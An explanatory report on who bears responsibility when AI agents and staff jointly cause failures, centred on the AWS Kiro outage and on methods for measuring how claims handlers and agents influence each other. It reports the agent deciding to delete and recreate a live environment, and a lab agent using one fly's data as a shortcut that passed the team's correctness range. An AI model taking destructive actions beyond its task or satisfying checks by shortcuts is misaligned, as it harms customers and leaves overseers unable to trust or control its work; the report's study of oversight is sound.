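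Model versions and settings usually reveal little about individual employees, so the insurer can keep them for years. The approval is part of the record of the payment, and the insurer may need it for legal claims, which in Germany generally expire after three years. Review times, screenshots and planted-error results reveal more about the handler and matter less to most investigations. The insurer could delete these early, but keep those for a particular case as soon as someone raises a concern about it.

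Deleting records early can also hurt the handler. A record of the afternoon's work might show that the handler had to review 200 claims in three hours, which would help explain the mistake. The insurer could keep daily totals of claims and available staff for this purpose, without recording how long each person spent on each case.

SB 947 gives Californian employers a reason to keep more records, because they may have to prove how they decided to dismiss someone. Employees may want the details kept too. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill entitled workers to a copy of their most recent 12 months of data, while the final version gives them only a description. A description may not be enough for a handler accused of missing a planted error. Dong and colleagues found that some planted errors are invalid, so the handler may need to see the original case to show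 that the answer was reasonable.

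## Who answers when an agent and an employee both contributed to a failure

In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after engineers let an AI agent make changes. Amazon blamed the user, while employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed the agent and the freedom it had been given. They agree on many of the events and disagree mainly about which one caused the outage.

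### The Kiro outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and the agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

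Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon traced the problem to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. The company had also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action.

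TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, so the account of what the agent did rests on anonymous sources. Neither side has publicly identified who granted the role. The "user" who made the error could be the engineer who ran Kiro or someone who had set up the permissions earlier. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting anything. The engineer may have turned off approval requests, or may have approved this one without reading it, as people with approval fatigue do.

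The accounts also conflict over a second incident, which reportedly involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about where it happened. Amazon sells these agents to its cloud customers, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The anonymous employees may also have had reasons to blame the tools or the managers who promoted them.

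After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon did not say whether an agent's access needs the same review as an engineer's. The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile these measures with a simple user error. Companies do add safeguards after ordinary human mistakes. But if a second reviewer could have stopped the outage, the lack of review was part of the cause, and an individual engineer would not normally decide whether AWS requires review. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". This supports Amazon's claim that the problem was not specific to AI, but it also suggests a management problem.

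A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one involved "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon again said that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let an engineering team's error do more damage than it should have.

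### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. Elish developed the idea from several high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

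The AWS engineer may have been in this position, but there is too little public evidence to be sure. If someone else had set up the role and the engineer had no reason to expect a deletion, calling it "user error" misplaced the blame. If the engineer had widened the role and switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, the phrase was fairer. Amazon did not name the engineer, and none of these reports mentions any punishment.

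Blame can also shift from people to the agent. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues with 1,261 managers and executives in HR and finance. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told them that the author was either an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Overall, most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

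Among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees", those who thought they were checking the work of an AI named Alex-3 monitored it 16% less intensively than those who thought they were checking the work of an unnamed tool. They also relied more on further review by others and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. One manager said that when an agent called Kevin makes an error, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The result appeared only in this subgroup and needs replication, but it suggests that an employer can weaken review just by presenting software as a colleague.

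### What an overseer needs

Whether a person is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had, and a stop button alone says little about that. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its final output.
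- **Control:** they can limit its tools and data, and forbid certain actions.
- **Intervention:** they can pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, because someone who can't tell what an agent is doing won't know when to stop it. Passi and Singh find that builders still tend to focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

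Their evidence comes from fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the results fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its results.

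The other example is a hazard that the lead researcher described, though Passi and Singh do not report a run in which it occurred. An agent has to use data from several files to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks this when it moves data between the two languages, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The researcher first checks whether the left and right legs alternate, as they should when a fly walks. They may still appear to alternate after the shift, so a person could make this sensible check and miss the error.

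Reading the full trace would take longer than many employers allow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The agent's own summary would be quicker to read but less reliable.

The fieldwork covers a team whose job was to find agents' mistakes, so it cannot show how often these failures happen or how many ordinary users would catch them. Passi and Singh also don't test whether meeting the four conditions reduces harm. Their examples do show that checking only the result can be inadequate, even for an expert reviewer.

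They divide the duties between an agent's builder and its deployer. Builders should let users trace each part of an output back to the steps behind it, explain the settings that restrict the agent, and tailor what is displayed to the user and the task. Before adopting an agent, deployers should obtain the right to see logs and commission independent reviews. They should also give overseers time and training, decide who can halt the agent or withdraw its access, and arrange further checks above the level of the individual user.

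Amazon both built and deployed the agent in the Kiro case. A customer using another company's agent could at least have asked whether the fault lay with its own permissions or with the supplier's agent. Amazon was responsible for both, and calling the failure "user error" attributed it to Amazon in neither role.

### Holding the agent's user responsible

According to legal advice to employers in The National Law Review, an agent cannot be accountable, so responsibility "falls on the employee who deployed the AI agent for the particular task". The advice also recommends that employers decide who will supervise each agent and what the supervision will involve. These recommendations concern workplace policy, and whether the company owes a customer compensation is a separate question. The advice also raises the question of whether an agent that writes from a company email address could commit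 the employer to an employee's leave arrangement.

The rule gives employees a reason to check the result, because they know before they start that they will have to answer for it. Under the rule, nobody can close an investigation by deciding that Kevin made a mistake. Kropp, of the consulting firm BCG, similarly told Fortune (2026) that an employer cannot fire software, so "some human person has to be responsible for that process".

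But the rule treats people alike even when they had different amounts of control. Suppose two payroll clerks each use an agent to update 300 employees' bank details. The first has a morning to compare the changes with the employees' requests and can stop the agent at any time. The second has to start the agent at the end of a shift, sees only a message that it has finished, and has no authority to delay the payments. If both agents enter a wrong account number, the rule makes both clerks responsible. Disciplining the first clerk might encourage more careful checks, but the second could do nothing differently next time.

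Instructions raise the same difficulty. An engineer who asks an agent to repair a service could face criticism for not telling it to leave the environment in place. Passi and Singh observe that brief instructions leave the agent too much discretion, but spelling out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating. It is reasonable to expect a user to rule out obvious dangers, but not every harmful action an agent might take.

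Employees may also feel that they have to use the agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of its AI tool. The goal does not show that anyone pressed the engineers to use Kiro for this repair, but an employer that sets such a goal helps decide that its staff will take these risks.

Punishing the user can also make the next failure harder to investigate. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, a guide to how the company reviews incidents, notes that the person who knows most about an event often has the most at stake. It therefore advises companies to reward full disclosure and not to use the review to assign blame.

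An employer can keep most of the rule's clarity by separating the duty to explain a failure from discipline for it. The employee who starts the agent would always have to report what they asked it to do, what they checked and when they noticed a problem. Any discipline would depend on whether they had the time, information and authority to prevent the failure.

### A counterfactual test

One way to find out who could have prevented a failure is to imagine changing one condition at a time and ask whether the failure would still have happened. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test of causation. The answers below assume that the newspaper's sources were right and that the deletion caused the Kiro outage.

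| What might have been different | Would the outage still have happened? | Who controlled this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The role did not permit deletion of the environment | Almost certainly not | Whoever set up or approved the role |
| A second person had to approve the change | Perhaps not, depending on that person's scrutiny | Managers who set the approval rules |
| The agent chose a smaller repair | Probably not | Kiro's developers, and the engineer through the instructions |
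| The engineer had to confirm the deletion | Perhaps not, if the engineer read the request | The engineer, and whoever controlled the settings and workload |

Several of these changes could have prevented the outage, so it has no single cause. People should be responsible for the conditions they controlled. Whoever approved an unnecessarily broad role is responsible for that, even if the engineer also failed to read a warning. The engineer's failure does not excuse the managers who left out a second review, nor does theirs excuse the engineer. Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%, because two people may each have been able to prevent the whole failure.

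Amazon may be right that a misconfigured role could have led to an outage without AI, but the counterfactual test is whether it would have done so that day. If an engineer working by hand would have made a smaller repair, the agent's choice contributed to the outage, even though the broad role made it possible. Engineers who know how Cost Explorer works could judge this better than outsiders.

An investigator can only estimate the probability that a second reviewer would have prevented the AWS outage. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the second reviewer at AWS had been equally inattentive, the outage would still have had about an 86% chance of happening. A colleague who examines one change to a live system would presumably do much better than someone clicking through dozens of requests, but could still miss the danger. Someone also has to pay for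 the time that extra reviews take. In Wiles's experiment, 98% of one group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly.

The test can give a misleading answer when two conditions would each have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose an agent could delete a database either through an engineer's role or with an old administrator password left in a file. Removing only one of these would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could have used the other. Each appears harmless when tested alone, so investigators have to test them together.

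Asking whether a failure would have happened without someone's action can identify too many causes. The Kiro outage would not have happened if Amazon had never built Kiro, but that does little to identify who should have acted differently. Responsibility depends on foresight as well as control. A person is more responsible if they had good reason to expect the danger and could reasonably have reduced it. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If others had warned managers beforehand, those managers would bear more responsibility than if the deletion had surprised everyone.

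Earlier exchanges between staff and agents may have created the conditions. A team whose agent has worked well for months may give it a broader role and stop asking colleagues to review its changes. Nobody has reported that this happened at AWS. Where this does happen, investigators who start with the day of the failure will find a careless engineer and miss how the agent's past success made the carelessness seem safe.

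### What AWS's own method would ask

AWS's guide recommends asking "why" repeatedly until investigators find the underlying causes. It warns against stopping at human error and says they should ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists finding only human errors, without providing training or automation to prevent them, as a bad practice. Amazon's public reply emphasised user error, but its new safeguards suggest that its internal review, which it has not published, went further.

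Repeated "why" questions usually follow one chain of causes. They might lead from the outage to the deletion, then to the broad role and the missing check on roles, but could easily miss the agent's choice of repair or the pressure to use AI. Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025) makes a related criticism of AWS's method, arguing that people who look for errors will not see how existing defects interact with other system behaviour to make an incident possible. In the retail incident, for example, the old wiki page may have been harmless while only engineers who knew it was out of date consulted it. An agent that presented the same advice as current could have made the page dangerous. Asking what would have happened with a corrected page, or with an agent that displayed the page's date, helps show how both the page and the agent contributed.

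### The records this needs

To apply the test, an investigator needs records of the conditions as well as the agent's actions:

- the permissions the agent had, who granted them, when and for what task;
- the instructions it received and its settings, including whether auto-approve was on;
- its trace, with the version of the model and the result of each command;
- every request for approval, what the person saw and how they responded;
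- the approval rules in force, and who had the authority to stop the agent;
- the time and workload of the people who were supposed to check it;
- earlier warnings and similar incidents, with the names of those who received them.

Statutory logs would cover only part of this list. AWS's guide recommends starting the timeline at the first trigger, not when the team noticed the problem, and explaining any gap longer than 10 to 15 minutes. If an agent had excessive permissions, the timeline may have to start months earlier, when someone granted them.

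The records also have to distinguish the agent from the person using it. If an agent works under an engineer's login, an access log may attribute a deletion to the engineer without showing whether the engineer or the agent chose it. In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that agents can use this identity instead of, for example, a human employee's permissions. That should make it easier to limit an agent's access and trace its actions. The log would still need to link the agent to the person who instructed it, so that investigators can identify both.

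Investigators should also keep earlier drafts of the incident report. Before Amazon's meeting about its retail outages in March 2026, an internal document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune. New evidence may have shown that the reference was wrong, or someone may have wanted to protect the AI tools' reputation. A version history that recorded who made the change and why would help investigators determine the reason.

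## How to measure influence in both directions

Gradual influence between staff and agents may never cause a failure obvious enough to prompt an incident investigation. To detect this influence, an organisation has to compare how staff and the agent decide similar cases at different times, and work out which of them has changed.

### What researchers have measured

Few studies follow both people and AI systems for long enough to measure how each influences the other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI systems that work together. In eight of them only the AI adapted, in 12 only the people did, and in seven both did. The other 23 had designs that allowed neither to adapt. Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode, so most could not have detected an influence that builds up over weeks.

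Moghaddam and Alipour write that "almost nothing scores the loop", meaning that almost nothing measures whether adaptation improves joint results over time. They chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, not to represent all research, so seven in 50 is only a rough sign of how rare studies of mutual adaptation are.

They propose that a proper test should follow the same people and AI through repeated episodes, each time comparing their joint result with the better of what the people and the AI achieve alone. This standard is hard to meet. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The test would also check throughout, rather than once at the end, whether people's reliance on the AI matches its reliability.

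Measurements of how people behave around machines can be hard to interpret. In one imagined example, an operator who shares a factory aisle with robots no longer looks up when one approaches. The operator may have learned that the robot always stops, or may have become complacent, and the difference appears only when the robot does something unusual. A claims handler who approves payments in five seconds presents the same problem, which is one reason to plant errors and see whether the handler catches them.

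### Two frameworks for organisations

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for organising oversight that separates the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and can intervene. One person can have a role in both layers.

They divide oversight into three kinds. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs, as when a claims handler refuses a payment. In systemic oversight, someone examines results over days or weeks and may retrain the AI or redesign the job. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Mutual influence falls mainly under systemic oversight, because a handler who sees one case at a time can hardly notice a shift in their own judgement.

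Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting this. An organisation writes down what the AI does, how it tends to fail, and what skills and authority its overseers have. For each kind of oversight, it then describes which signals people watch and how often, how they interpret them, and which interventions they can make. It also sets out the rules for decisions and how people record their reasons. When Gaube and colleagues applied the template to a hiring system, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. They tried the template in four fields but did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer failures.

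The template describes an arrangement at one moment. It covers overseers' abilities but not how working with the AI changes those abilities, although Gaube and colleagues discuss the loss of expertise as an open problem. An organisation could fill in the template every six months and compare the versions.

Thomas Herrmann, who studies work and technology at the University of Bochum, developed a second framework with Sabine Pfeiffer. In *Keeping the organization in the loop*, Herrmann (2025) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" achieves little unless managers give that person the time, training and backing to overrule the AI. The framework therefore covers how managers' rules and the way staff apply them affect each other. It also calls for checking whether staff had good reason to overrule the AI and whether they keep making the same correction. If they do, it may be better to reconfigure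 the AI.

The framework grew out of research on predictive maintenance, in which software warns that a machine may be about to fail. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a German car manufacturer where many early warnings were false, and operators had to inspect the machine each time. The operators documented what they did about each warning, partly to guide colleagues and partly to help improve the system.

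Managers there worried that staff would adjust the warning thresholds to give themselves less maintenance work, and considered letting only a few "key users" change them. Operators thought these users might know too little about the individual machines. A log of who changed each threshold and why, and of how many real faults the system then missed, would help settle this disagreement. The study of this plant used company documents and four interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is.

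Neither framework includes a calculation of how far staff and AI have influenced each other, but two of Herrmann's suggestions come close. One is to encourage employees to form their own view before they see the AI's proposal. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the other, using the example of an operator who wants to raise the threshold for warnings about a pump. The operator can go through old cases in which the pump failed and check whether the system would still have warned of the failure. An organisation that did both regularly, on enough cases, could measure influence in each direction.

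### A minimal record

Such measurements require five kinds of information:

| What to record | Example from a claims team | What it helps to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's version, settings and memory | The model, instructions and stored notes in use on 3 March | Why the agent's recommendations changed |
| What the employee saw, and when | The recommendation appeared before the handler decided | Whether the handler agreed independently |
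| What the employee did | Paid, refused or asked for more evidence | How staff decisions changed |
| The later outcome | An audit, a successful complaint or a repayment | Whether the decision was right |
| Changes in workload or targets | A new target of 30 claims a day from 1 May | Other reasons for a change |

The last row is easy to forget because the information is usually in a manager's email, not in the agent's log. If a target and a new agent version arrive in the same week, nobody can tell afterwards which one made staff agree more often, so it is better to introduce them at different times.

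The record does not include keystrokes, screenshots or webcam images. Moghaddam and Alipour describe data on clicks and edits as cheap and less intrusive than video. Their imagined factory has no cameras because visitors who cross the aisle have not consented to being filmed.

Monitoring requires a dated copy of the agent's memory, since the agent may overwrite its own notes. The agent also has to make a recommendation on every case, including cases where the employee will not see the recommendation, so that there is always something to compare the employee's decision with.

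### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A claims team handles 4,000 cases in each of two periods and pays or refuses each claim. In a random 5% of cases, the software hides the agent's recommendation until the handler has decided. These 200 cases in each period are the unaided sample. In each period, the insurer also runs the current agent on an archive of 1,000 cases that staff decided before the agent was introduced.

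| Agreement between | Cases per period | First period | Second period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent and staff who saw its advice | 3,800 | 88% | 95% |
| The agent and staff who did not | 200 | 80% | 89% |
| The agent and the original decisions on archived cases | 1,000 | 80% | 81% |

Most employers would have only the data in the first row, which has several possible explanations. Handlers may be deferring to the agent more, they may have come to judge claims as it does, or the agent may have changed.

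The unaided sample removes the immediate effect of seeing the advice, because staff decide alone. Agreement still rose by 9 points. In the archived cases, the staff's decisions are fixed and only the agent can change. Agreement there rose by 1 point, so about 8 of the 9 points came from staff moving towards the agent.

Deference may have increased too. In the first period, staff disagreed with the agent in 20% of cases when deciding alone but in only 12% when they saw its advice, so the advice removed 40% of the disagreements. In the second period, the rates were 11% and 5%, so the advice removed about 55%. Both estimates assume that advice never turns agreement into disagreement. The sample of unaided decisions is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the increase.

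### How certain the result is

The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is about 3.6 points for the 9-point rise:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 200) ≈ 0.036

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2 to 16 points. Agreement almost certainly rose, but the insurer knows only roughly by how much. With 400 unaided cases per period, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

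The archive gives a more precise estimate because the same cases appear in both periods. Suppose the agent changed its recommendation on 50 of the 1,000 cases, 30 times towards the original decision and 20 times away from it. The net change is 1 point, with a standard error of 0.7. The staff's change of 8 points is 7 points larger, with a standard error of about 3.9 on that difference, so staff probably moved further, but a second comparison would be worthwhile. All these calculations treat cases as independent, so the true standard errors are larger if handlers have very different habits.

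The result also depends on how the insurer chooses and presents the cases. The software has to select the unaided sample at random, because handlers might pick easy claims. Handlers also must not learn the recommendation from another source, such as a colleague or the order of the queue. They may take more care than usual because they notice that the advice is missing.

After the handler records a decision, the software can show the agent's recommendation and let the handler change the decision, so that customers still benefit from the agent. The measurement uses only the first decision. This procedure protects customers more than it protects the handlers' judgement, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment learned the network's bias even though they always answered first.

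### Other explanations for the change

Staff and agent can start to agree more often without either influencing the other. If the insurer changes its rules on storm damage, for example, both may follow the new rules. To check for this, the insurer can run the first period's agent on the second period's unaided cases. If the old agent agrees with staff on about 87% of them, staff have adopted judgments the agent was already making. If it agrees on only 80%, staff and the new agent have both changed their judgments, and a common cause is more likely. The insurer has to run this test while the old version is still available, since vendors eventually withdraw their models.

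Even if staff moved to the agent's old position, something else, such as a training course, may have caused the shift. Comparing them with a similar team that starts using the agent later would help rule this out. If that team's unaided decisions shift by as much before it has the agent, the agent is probably not the cause.

The insurer can also test what caused the agent's 1-point shift by running the second period's model with the first period's instructions and memory. If the shift disappears, changes to the instructions and memory caused it, and many of those changes came from staff. If it remains, the new model caused it, though the vendor may have trained that model on staff feedback.

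The archive test also requires that the agent see each file as it was when staff made their decision, without later letters or complaints. The original decisions must not be in the agent's memory or training data, because an agent that has access to them will seem to have moved towards the staff.

Staff may have considerable influence on the agent even when the archive test shows only a small net shift. If they now approve nearly everything it recommends, and the vendor trains it on those approvals, the loop is active but feeds the agent's own opinions back to it, so they hardly change.

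### Learning from the agent or copying its errors

Agreement says nothing about who is right. To find out, the insurer can ask an expert to decide the 200 unaided cases again without seeing the agent's recommendation or the handler's decision. In this blind audit, suppose the agent turns out to be right in 180 of the 200 cases in each period. The rise in agreement from 80% to 89% could then have happened in two very different ways:

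| Unaided cases in which | First period | Second period, if staff learned | Second period, if staff copied errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and agent were both right | 156 | 174 | 162 |
| Only the agent was right | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Only staff were right | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Both were wrong | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Staff accuracy | 86% | 95% | 83% |

If staff learned, they now get many claims right they used to get wrong, and they still catch as many of the agent's mistakes as before. If they copied, they now make 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes themselves, compared with four of 20 in the first period.

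Staff accuracy alone would be a poor warning of copying, because a fall from 86% to 83% in samples of this size could easily be chance. The rise in shared mistakes from four to 16 is much less likely to be chance. In practice, staff will probably learn from the agent on some types of claim and copy its errors on others.

The insurer could make the comparison that Moghaddam and Alipour recommend by auditing some of the cases in which handlers saw the agent's advice. The agent alone is 90% accurate here. If handlers who see its advice are only 88% accurate, their review is making the decisions slightly worse, and the insurer should find out which correct recommendations they overrule. If they are 96% accurate, handlers and the agent do better together than either does alone.

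The expert has to be independent of the agent as well as blind to its answer. An expert who uses the same agent for other work may have picked up its errors and would mark them as correct. Repeated audits would also give an organisation figures to use in the earlier model of how a shared bias grows.

### Reducing what the employer sees

None of these calculations requires naming employees in the final report. Within legal limits, an employer can protect staff in several ways, but each way also hides some information.

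Team-level reporting gives managers a single figure, which hides differences between colleagues. 89% agreement could mean that everyone is at 89%, or that half are at 98% and half at 80%. Managers could also mistake turnover for influence. If experienced handlers leave and recruits who learned the job from the agent replace them, the team's figure rises although nobody has changed their mind. The software could calculate a separate figure for people who worked in both periods, then delete the names.

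An employer might report nothing on groups of fewer than ten, so that managers don't see figures for only one or two people. The employer also has to prevent subtraction, because a manager who sees the totals for eleven handlers and for ten of them can work out the eleventh person's result. A minimum group size hides what happens in small specialist teams, which may use the agent quite differently from everyone else. Merging these teams into larger groups can make this worse, since one team's rise may cancel out another's fall.

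Deleting records early limits what a leak can expose and what a future manager can reuse. But if the insurer keeps only the counts, it cannot correct them if it later discovers that the log assigned the wrong agent version to half the cases. It can archive the cases without the handlers' names, but they still contain customers' details, which it must protect and justify keeping.

Automated summaries are useful for text, such as the questions staff ask an agent. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group, leaving out groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions, not the conversations. An insurer with a similar tool might learn that handlers now ask the agent about flood exclusions much more often than in spring.

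A tool that shows analysts only summaries of conversations hides rare events, including a serious problem that only one employee has noticed. Analysts who cannot open the conversations also cannot check whether the summaries are right. If the summarising model changes, it may sort the same conversations differently, which would make it look as if staff had changed their behaviour. The employer could test each new version on a fixed set of conversations from volunteers. The software still has to process everything staff write, so the company collects just as much data even though analysts see less of it.

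### Cost and small teams

The measurements mainly require people's time. Suppose a claim takes 15 minutes with the agent's advice and 30 without it. The 200 unaided cases then take 50 extra hours per period, and a blind audit of all 200 at half an hour each takes another 100. The team spends about 1,000 hours on its 4,000 cases, so the measurements would add 15%.

The insurer can save much of this time by auditing fewer of the cases in which staff and agent agreed. In the second period they disagreed on 22 of the 200. If the expert reviews all 22 and a random 60 of the other 178, the audit takes 41 hours instead of 100. The insurer then scales up the result from the 60 to all 178, which makes its estimate of shared mistakes less precise. It should still audit some of the agreed cases, because they include every mistake that staff have copied from the agent.

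For a small team, the percentages are too imprecise to be useful. Three handlers with 300 cases between them per period would have only 15 in a 5% sample, and the standard error for the same 9-point rise would be about 13 points. To match the larger team's precision, they would have to decide 200 of their 300 cases without the agent and lose most of its benefit. They could combine several periods, but the agent may change from one period to the next. Several firms that use the same agent could also pool their counts, perhaps through a trade association, though their rules and types of claim may differ.

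The archive test is more practical because it requires computing time but little work from staff. A small firm with a few hundred old decisions can run it whenever the vendor announces a new version. To measure the agent's influence on staff, the handlers could decide the same 30 old cases once a year without the agent. Reusing the cases keeps the difficulty constant, although the handlers may remember some of them.

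Three people can also discuss the cases together. At a pump manufacturer that Herrmann studied, service technicians and data analysts work out together why the AI has flagged a machine and whether the problem is real. Handlers could do the same each month with a few claims on which they and the agent disagreed, and a few on which everyone agreed. They would learn less about the size of any shift but more about the reasons for it. A minimum group size cannot keep three people anonymous, because everyone will know who decided what, so it may be best to keep the results within the team.
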